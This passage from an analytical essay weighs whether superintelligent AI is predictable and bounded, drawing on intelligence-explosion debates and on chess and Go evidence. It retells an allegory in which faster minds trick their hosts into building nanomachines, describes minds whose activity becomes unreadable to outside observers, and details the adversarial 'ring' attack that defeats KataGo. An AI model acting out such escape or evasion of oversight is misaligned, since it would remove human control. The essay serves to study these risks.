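Yampolskiy supports the proof with two established ideas from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavior. People can still decide this for some particular programs, and can favor those programs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that the only way to learn what some complex programs will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells by fixed rules. They found that some systems that are unpredictable cell by cell are predictable at the level of larger blocks.

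He also proposes estimating how surprising a system's actions will be from the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. In chess this can't be right beyond a certain point, because White has only 20 legal first moves. Someone who considers them all equally likely learns log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, on seeing the move, whether White is a club player, Kasparov or a superintelligence. So a very large gap in intelligence need not make single actions harder to predict than a small gap does.

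Yampolskiy distinguishes being unable to predict a system from being unable to explain or comprehend it, and says his result leaves room for statistical forecasts that do better than chance. The result doesn't affect forecasts of who will win, limits from physics, or predictions from instrumental convergence. He relies on instrumental convergence in a stronger form than Bostrom's, saying that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. A sufficiently intelligent AI that wanted to become as unintelligent as possible would be a counterexample.

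The paper concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but this doesn't follow from the proof alone. To guarantee that a system is safe, people have to know which results it could bring about, not which action it will choose. The novice can't predict the chess program's next move but knows it will be harmless, because the program can only output chess moves. For a system that acts in the wider world, people would have to rule out strategies that nobody has thought of, and a proof about single actions doesn't establish whether they can.

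## Arguments that superintelligence would far exceed humans, and arguments for a ceiling

Physics allows for minds much stronger than human ones, since Lloyd's limit on the speed of a one-kilogram computer is at least 10³¹ times the highest estimate for the brain. But extra computing power may not add much intelligence, and some problems may be unsolvable at any level of intelligence.

### The village idiot and Einstein

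In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky called it parochial to see intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein, a view people form because they deal only with other people in everyday life. In his lectures he drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and a long empty stretch to the right. He placed Einstein and the village idiot very close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with at most minor genetic differences between them. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either in design. Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that "Einstein should be way off on the right".

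The two men may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's line shows how similar two brains are in design, whereas Einstein's large lead over almost everyone is in achievement. If both men were right, a tiny difference in design can make an enormous difference in results, which would help anyone trying to build a superintelligence.

The diagram gives no evidence of how far the line extends to the right. Yudkowsky filled that end with planet-sized computers and other minds from science fiction, and admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. He had better evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level at least somewhat. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. It would be surprising if such a brain were the best possible one for physics.

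### Four million bits from the stars

The day before, Yudkowsky had posted *That Alien Message*, a story meant to show what a mind further along the line could do. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star every second. Each change carries one bit. The stars stop after about seven weeks, having sent 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256).

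People work out from the repetitions that they have a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. They suspect that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, which lets them start on the laws of motion, and the third forces a major correction. By the fifth, they know roughly what to expect. The senders turn out to be rather stupid beings whose computer is probably running our universe. People learn the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes the people half a billion years, which is three days for the senders.

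The people in the story therefore live about 60 billion times faster than the senders. They are also cleverer, but their main advantages are time and numbers, so the story mostly illustrates what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Vinge thought a fast mind would soon run out of new thoughts, but Yudkowsky's characters avoid this because new people keep being born and taking over the work.

Yudkowsky also used the story to answer the objection that a finite amount of data can support only so much inference. He agreed that there is a limit, since one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones. Reaching this limit would require Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs,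 but needs infinite computing power. He argued that a limit can be finite and still be far above anything people do.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. He said only that it would be considering the theory, perhaps behind Newton's. The blogger titotal, who investigated the claim, took it as part of a general point about how powerful superintelligences could be. At thirty frames a second, the apple falls about two centimetres by the third frame. The two theories' predictions for that fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could show which theory is right. A better mind can think of more hypotheses, but it may need the same measurements as we do to choose between them.

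### Whether gains in intelligence keep paying

Chalmers expected AI as intelligent as an average human within centuries, AI+ (more intelligent than any human) within decades of that, and AI++ (far more intelligent than any human) within decades of AI+. He thought a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop this.

The step to AI+ depends on whether the method that produced human-level AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it. Sexual reproduction produces human-level minds but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point, improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

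The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the machines reach it in 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

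Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper limit on intelligence. He also argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to produce a computer and the average person to produce nothing important. The comparison is not very convincing, because Turing also had a mathematical education that most people lacked. The argument from evolution is better, but gains in intelligence could shrink long before they reached any limit. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

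The percentages also depend on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the same 10 per cent steps become equal additions, and the growth no longer looks explosive. Chalmers therefore restated the argument in terms of particular abilities, which avoids having to define intelligence. If good programmers can write AIs that program better than they do, programming ability may explode. Other abilities will follow only if they are connected with programming, and he left open how many are.

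In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get from investing its intelligence in improving itself. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, in which the number *k* is how many further neutrons each neutron leads to on average. He set out three positions on the equivalent number for intelligence:

| | Argument | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1, the "fizzle" | Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain | People can build AIs as good as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the AIs are not worth their cost |
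| *k* just above 1, the "combustion" | The world economy, full of clever people reinvesting what they gain, has grown roughly exponentially | Growth gradually speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year |
| *k* well above 1, the "explosion" | Human ancestors became much more capable without exponentially more evolution, and an AI can also redesign its own brain, which people never could | One AI improves itself quickly and then invents its own manufacturing technology |

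The speed of the process depends on delays as well as on *k*. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If 0.6 per cent of the neutrons had not been delayed, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*. By analogy, an AI that can rewrite its own software would improve much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

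Yudkowsky favoured an intelligence explosion, citing evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is evidence that returns did not collapse as intelligence evolved to the human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens beyond that level, and engineers may not face the same difficulties as evolution did. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

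The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the returns to research will fall. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of research on them fell eighteenfold. Keeping up the pace therefore took far more people and money. But the example also supports Thorstad's opponents, because twenty-one doublings make a chip about two million times as capable. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, the supply of researchers could have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. Thorstad's other objection would still apply, which is that AI needs progress in search, computation, storage and other areas at once, and any one of them could become a bottleneck.

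A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, suggested that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing gains. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, then after a time *T* it is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Intelligence would then grow about 300-fold between *T* = 10 and *T* = 1,000, whereas growth of 10 per cent per unit of time would multiply it by about 10⁴¹. The post's author found the slower growth very plausible but said nobody could know for sure.

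### A maximum, and who would notice an explosion

Intelligence could also grow quickly and then stop. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used an exact definition under which intelligence has a maximum. The definition treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A hypothetical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but it would need infinite computing power, so real agents can only approach that score.

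A maximum score leaves open how much better than us a mind could be. Hutter imagined chess programs whose scores approach 1, the score for perfect play. If we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), a program at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.999 gets 1,000, and perfect play gets infinity. Hutter thought the original scale more natural and did not consider the rise toward infinity a real explosion. But he added that a tiny lead near the top might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race. He doubted that people are already close to the maximum but could not rule it out.

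Hutter also asked who would notice an explosion. He imagined a society of software minds on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their virtual world speed up together, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into adding more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. People outside can at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually the society may look like noise to them, because it has good reasons to compress its information and perfectly compressed data look random. An explosion might then happen without either group being able to observe it.

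The apparent noise would be a matter of format, just as a compressed film looks random without the right software to play it. Hutter himself noted that if people are not too far below the maximum intelligence, a slow-motion recording would let them grasp what was happening inside. They would easily notice an explosion that spread outward by turning more and more matter into computers, because they would be competing with it for resources and would probably have to flee.

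### Squirrels, octopuses and coins

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, denied that Yudkowsky's line exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, he argued that intelligence consists of many separate abilities. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly argued that engineers can't make a machine the best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. He expected many strange new kinds of mind, better than us in some ways and worse in others. He also argued that every ability has a limit, and asked why we should assume that the limits are far above us.

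CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found these arguments unconvincing. One mind can exceed another in almost every ability that matters, even if those abilities can't be combined into a single score, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only this. The squirrel's memory, for example, does not help it when people cut down its wood. Trade-offs between abilities limit a mind most when its resources are fixed, and a machine with a thousand times the hardware could contain a thousand specialists. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can then create a still greater one.

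His objection to what he called "thinkism" is stronger. He wrote that no mind could learn how cells age just by reading the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist until somebody does the experiments. This limits how quickly a superintelligence could achieve things, as Max More had argued in 1998, but not how intelligent it could be.

The same year, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind works only with the body, upbringing and culture that it fits. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. If brains were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, but most don't. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem,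 under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and answered the theorem with coins. Over all possible sequences of heads and tails, no way of guessing the next toss is better than any other. But the real world contains patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than others can. Laplace's rule of succession assumes only that a coin has some fixed bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

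(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails one chance in six. Because it can learn any bias, it is more general than a rule that always gives heads 73 per cent. A person is more general still. A person can see that the sequence HTTHTTHTT repeats and predict every toss, while Laplace's rule only learns that about a third of the tosses are heads. Yudkowsky saw no reason why people should be the most general learners possible.

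Yudkowsky answered the point about geniuses by noting that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. He asked why most of Chollet's other arguments would not also prove that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, which depend on their bodies and surroundings too. This is a good test for arguments that claim to rule out superhuman intelligence altogether, but it is less useful against Chollet's claim that other things hold progress back, since that is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster, because they would have to wait for their computers, but that would still mean a century of research in two years.

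### The argument from chaos

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence points out that such an intellect would need complete data, a complete model of the world and enough computing power, and that Laplace knew this combination was impossible. Lawrence had argued in 2016 that errors build up as any forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. He concluded that intelligence has a limit, just as the precision of a machine tool does.

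The weather is the standard example, because small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. Suppose that they double every day. An error of size *e* today becomes *e* × 2ᵗ after *t* days, so a forecast is useful until that reaches the largest error we can tolerate, *E*. It therefore lasts

log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Measurements a thousand times more accurate divide the error *e* by a thousand, or about 2¹⁰, which extends the forecast by about ten days. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about twenty. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10¹¹⁰ times more accurate. Superintelligence would not help with this, because even a forecaster with a perfect model has to start from the measurements.

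This is a real ceiling on long-range weather forecasts, but it limits a mind's achievements much less, because a mind that can keep acting does not need to see so far ahead. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing the weather three weeks in advance, by changing course as the weather changes. The ceiling matters most for decisions that nobody can revise later. Lawrence himself thought the limit to intelligence was probably far above us. But he did not expect the results to be unimaginable, since computers were already far better than people at predicting the weather and he could easily imagine that.

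### What expert forecasters can do

Kaj Sotala, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied to Lawrence in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He agreed that prediction has limits but doubted that people are close to them, and he looked for evidence in research on human experts. Experts learn to recognise which features of a situation matter and use this knowledge to run mental simulations. These simulations usually have no more than about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer model can have thousands of variables.

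Sotala's main evidence came from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the European Union. The project graded forecasts by Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst); always answering 50 per cent earns 0.5. In the first year the best participants, whom the organisers called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

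That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that politics is like the weather. If political errors doubled every day, forecasting 200 days further ahead would require information about 10⁶⁰ times more accurate. The superforecasters had no such information, and some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting. Either errors grow much more slowly for questions like these, or the other forecasters were far from the limit. But most of the questions concerned the next year or so, so the contest is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead. The superforecasters were also human, so their success does not show how much better than the best people a forecaster could be.

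In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are few real-world tasks on which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. On many other tasks, they argued, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and trained people are already close to that minimum. As examples, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

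The superforecasters' Brier score of about 0.07 is what someone would get by always giving 81 per cent to the outcome that then occurred, so their forecasts fell short of perfect. Part of the remaining error was due to chance, and the score doesn't show how much a better forecaster could have removed, so we can't tell how close they were to that floor. The prediction will have failed if AI systems take a clear and lasting lead over trained people on political questions.

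Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that people and organisations are slow to change how they work, which would set the pace of AI's effects even if its abilities improved quickly. This slowness would limit how soon a very capable machine could transform the world, but not how capable the machine could become.

Research on human experts suggests that any ceiling may be much lower in some subjects than in others. Sotala found that people become skilled where they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, and often fail to improve where they don't, as with intelligence analysts. Machines that learn by practice also need such feedback. If it is their main limit, they could far exceed us in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, but exceed us by much less in judging a policy whose results take twenty years to appear.

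## Tests in chess and Go, 1997 to 2025

Every game of chess or Go ends with a clear result. Machines have been stronger than the best human players at chess since about 1997 and at Go since 2016, so these games provide the longest record of people playing against machines that outplay them.

Garry Kasparov lost his six-game match against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 by 3½ to 2½ (Naughton, *Kasparov*). In the second game, Deep Blue built up a positional advantage and then left him no counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019), this astonished Kasparov and other grandmasters, and he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he kept up for nearly twenty years. According to *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* (Los Angeles Times), he claimed that he had lost only because people had intervened in the machine. He seems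 to have taken the quality of the play as a sign that a person was behind it.

In a passage quoted in Juul's *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010), Kasparov wrote that matches between champions and computers were interesting only from 1994 to 2004. Before that the computers were too weak, and afterwards they were too strong, so anyone could predict the winner. The gap has since become very wide. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* puts the chess program Stockfish 17 above 3,600 Elo points, while the highest-rated human had 2,839 in August 2025. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the human could expect about one point from a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against their own kind.

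People were much worse at predicting when machines would win. Many had thought that automating Go would take at least another century, according to *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

### Move 37 and the other moves

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About 325 points on a Go board are still empty after 36 moves, so a random guess would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of being right. For this one move, predicting from detailed knowledge of how people play was therefore about thirty times worse than guessing at random.

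People remember move 37 because it was exceptional. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues compared millions of moves from the first 60 moves of professional games with the choices of KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. The professionals had chosen KataGo's preferred move about 40 per cent of the time. Professionals who tried to predict KataGo's opening moves by looking for the best one would therefore presumably have been right about as often. Single actions are hard to foresee, but in Go an expert can predict them far better than chance, and the program's advantage comes from the moves the expert would not have chosen.

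Go also provides evidence against a ceiling just above the human level. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all its games against leading professionals in 2017, including three against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, so a program with a perfect record against people still had plenty of room for improvement.

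Part of this lead comes from speed, because the programs examine many more positions than a person can, and part comes from better judgement. KataGo's neural network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe even without looking ahead, by one estimate in Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. That is some way below the best humans, but no human reaches that level by playing the first move that comes to mind.

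### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess as well as Go. Although it never saw a human game, it developed an understanding of chess that had something in common with ours. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could identify many human chess concepts from the activity of its network. AlphaZero also came to favour many of the opening moves that people favour, in roughly the same proportions.

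The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that contribute most to its strength. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers, whose representations they call "alien". The low figures show that human concepts are hard to find there, but do not establish whether people could learn whatever has replaced them.

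Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero chooses a plan, it prefers one sequence of positions to others that it has considered. Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred sequence and *z*ₜ⁻ for its activity at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total size (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) such that

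*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Such a vector represents something more present throughout the good plan than throughout the bad one. Keeping the vector small removes irrelevant detail. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed, so that thing is less present throughout the good plan.

This produced many vectors, of which the researchers kept fewer than 2 in 100. For each one, they first looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, then checked whether training it on some of those positions helped it with others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those vectors could be rebuilt as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

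The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

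| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen a few moves later for two less valuable pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. A world champion missed the plan, although it can be explained in a few sentences.

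Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated solutions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The researchers had also selected concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. But a short course of examples seems to have helped some of the best players alive find ideas they had mostly missed on their own.

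### Go players after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues scored a much larger sample, 5.8 million moves played by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the move KataGo would have made. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Before superhuman programs appeared, such a move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

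The players might only have memorised the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would not help. Quality also rose for the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choice. It rose for moves 21 to 50 too, and 99 per cent of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. This suggests that the players had absorbed some general lessons, but KataGo rated all the moves, so anyone who learned to favour the kinds of move it rates highly would score better.

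A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* is better evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source program like AlphaZero, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review cites Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality began to rise only when such a program became freely available in 2017, and that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Players were still far weaker than the program at that point.

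Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect in 118,000 games going back to 1600. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s had invented many. Programs that learned without human games had arrived at much the same openings as people had. This is compatible with what Shin's team found, since Beheim mainly counted which first moves were popular and Shin's team measured how well people played the moves that followed. But Beheim's result counts against Ke Jie's verdict. So does a study that Brinkmann and colleagues cite, which compared three centuries of human games with the moves a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would have chosen. The players' moves matched the program's more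 and more often as the games became more recent, so people had been moving towards its style of play long before such programs existed.

### How a player that loses to amateurs beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues built a Go program that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which is stronger than every professional. They trained it by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly, learning only from its own side of the games. To choose a move, it used KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply. This is a working version of the loophole in Yampolskiy's proof, in which a weaker mind predicts a stronger one by running a copy of it.

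The first attack tricked KataGo, when it was playing without looking ahead, into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the scoring. After the researchers closed that loophole, their program found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often its estimate falls only one move before the capture.

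The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs.

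KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one version, but after further training it was winning 47 per cent against the same network at a higher search setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied the developers' defence and two of their own:

- Against the strongest KataGo of May 2024, which had had much more of the extra training, a new attacker won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
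- The researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. It learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one, trained with less than 5 per cent of its computing, won 81 per cent of games at a lower but still superhuman setting.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, and found the same weakness. They now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only ever meets an opponent with its own blind spots.

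Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People can learn to defend against it in a few minutes and see the variations as much the same, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, especially when KataGo searched deeply.

Elo ratings forecast results well when players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but they can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. A forecaster who relied on ratings would have given the attacker almost no chance and would have been wrong in 97 games out of 100. The argument that a more intelligent machine is certain to defeat us has the same flaw. A machine could be better than people at nearly everything and still have a serious weakness that a much less capable opponent could exploit.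 KataGo's confidence did not indicate whether it had such a weakness.

The result shows that the weaker side is not certain to lose, but not that its odds are good, because the attackers had advantages that people might not have against a superintelligence. They could practise against a copy of their opponent and lose as often as they liked. KataGo does not learn during or between games, so it kept losing to the same trick. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before a computer search found it, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. A machine that people could not copy, and that learned from its first defeat, would be much harder to beat in this way.

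### What became of human and computer teams

In his 1993 essay, Vinge proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to know how a person could use that power "to get something even better". He hoped this would encourage research on amplifying human intelligence.

Kasparov tried the idea five years later in León, Spain, in a match where both players could use a computer. He called it Advanced Chess and wanted it to combine "the best of man and machine", as quoted in MetaFilter's *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010). The match ended 3–3, and he thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. The blog Teeming Multitudes (2010) reproduces Kasparov's account, in which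 teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and a strong player with a weak laptop could beat the chess supercomputer Hydra. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines, and HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes his summary of the winning combination as "weak human + machine + better process".

For a few years, Vinge's human-computer teams played better than either partner alone. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human had mostly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. This stopped helping once the programs became strong enough, and a program now makes that choice too.

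Results are similar in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult computers. A player posting on the chess site Lichess counted 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022, and concluded that humans no longer make a difference. The draws are weaker evidence than they look, because every entrant was a team of human and computer, and if good play by both sides always leads to a draw, even a helpful human could not turn one into a win. People do still contribute before the game starts. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes how its writer beat a Russian champion with a new twelfth move that was "human inspired and computer confirmed", and that programs had missed because it seems at first to lose a piece.

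In Go, an amateur who had heard of the ring attack could have saved KataGo from defeat by overruling it at the right moment. A much weaker partner that makes different mistakes can therefore be useful, but only if someone knows when to follow its advice.

### What the board leaves out

Everyone who watched AlphaGo knew its goal, because its designers had trained it only to win. The successful forecasts in chess and Go all relied on knowing the program's goal. None of these matches tested whether people can work out a superior mind's goals, or tell when those goals differ from what they had assumed.

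The rules also limit what either side can do. AlphaGo could only place a stone, pass or resign. It could not distract or threaten Lee Sedol, and he could not switch it off. Outside a game, the machine and the people opposing it would have many more options, and the results in chess and Go do not show which side would gain more from them.

Fixed rules also made the learning possible. AlphaGo Zero could play itself millions of times because a game takes little computation and the rules determine the winner. Play was also easy to grade in the studies of human learning. Schut and colleagues marked the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's, and Shin and colleagues scored professional moves with KataGo, which was reasonable because both programs' wins had established their strength. It would take longer to establish that an adviser on economic policy was superhuman.

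## What was anticipated about language models, 2020 to 2026

DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win at Go, so it was no surprise that it played to win. A language model's abilities are less directly tied to its training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. It learns translation, arithmetic and programming as by-products, without anyone building them in separately. Its makers may therefore know in advance how well it will predict text without knowing what else it will be able to do.

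Researchers measure the error in these predictions with a quantity called loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads "I really like", its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The overall loss is the average of this value across all tokens. It is 1.39 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, 0.69 if the probability is always one half, and 0 if it is always one.

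### A formula for the average error

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted formulas for how loss falls as developers increase the size of a model, the amount of text or the computation. A common version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, adds a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches:

*L* = *F* + *A*/*C*ᵅ

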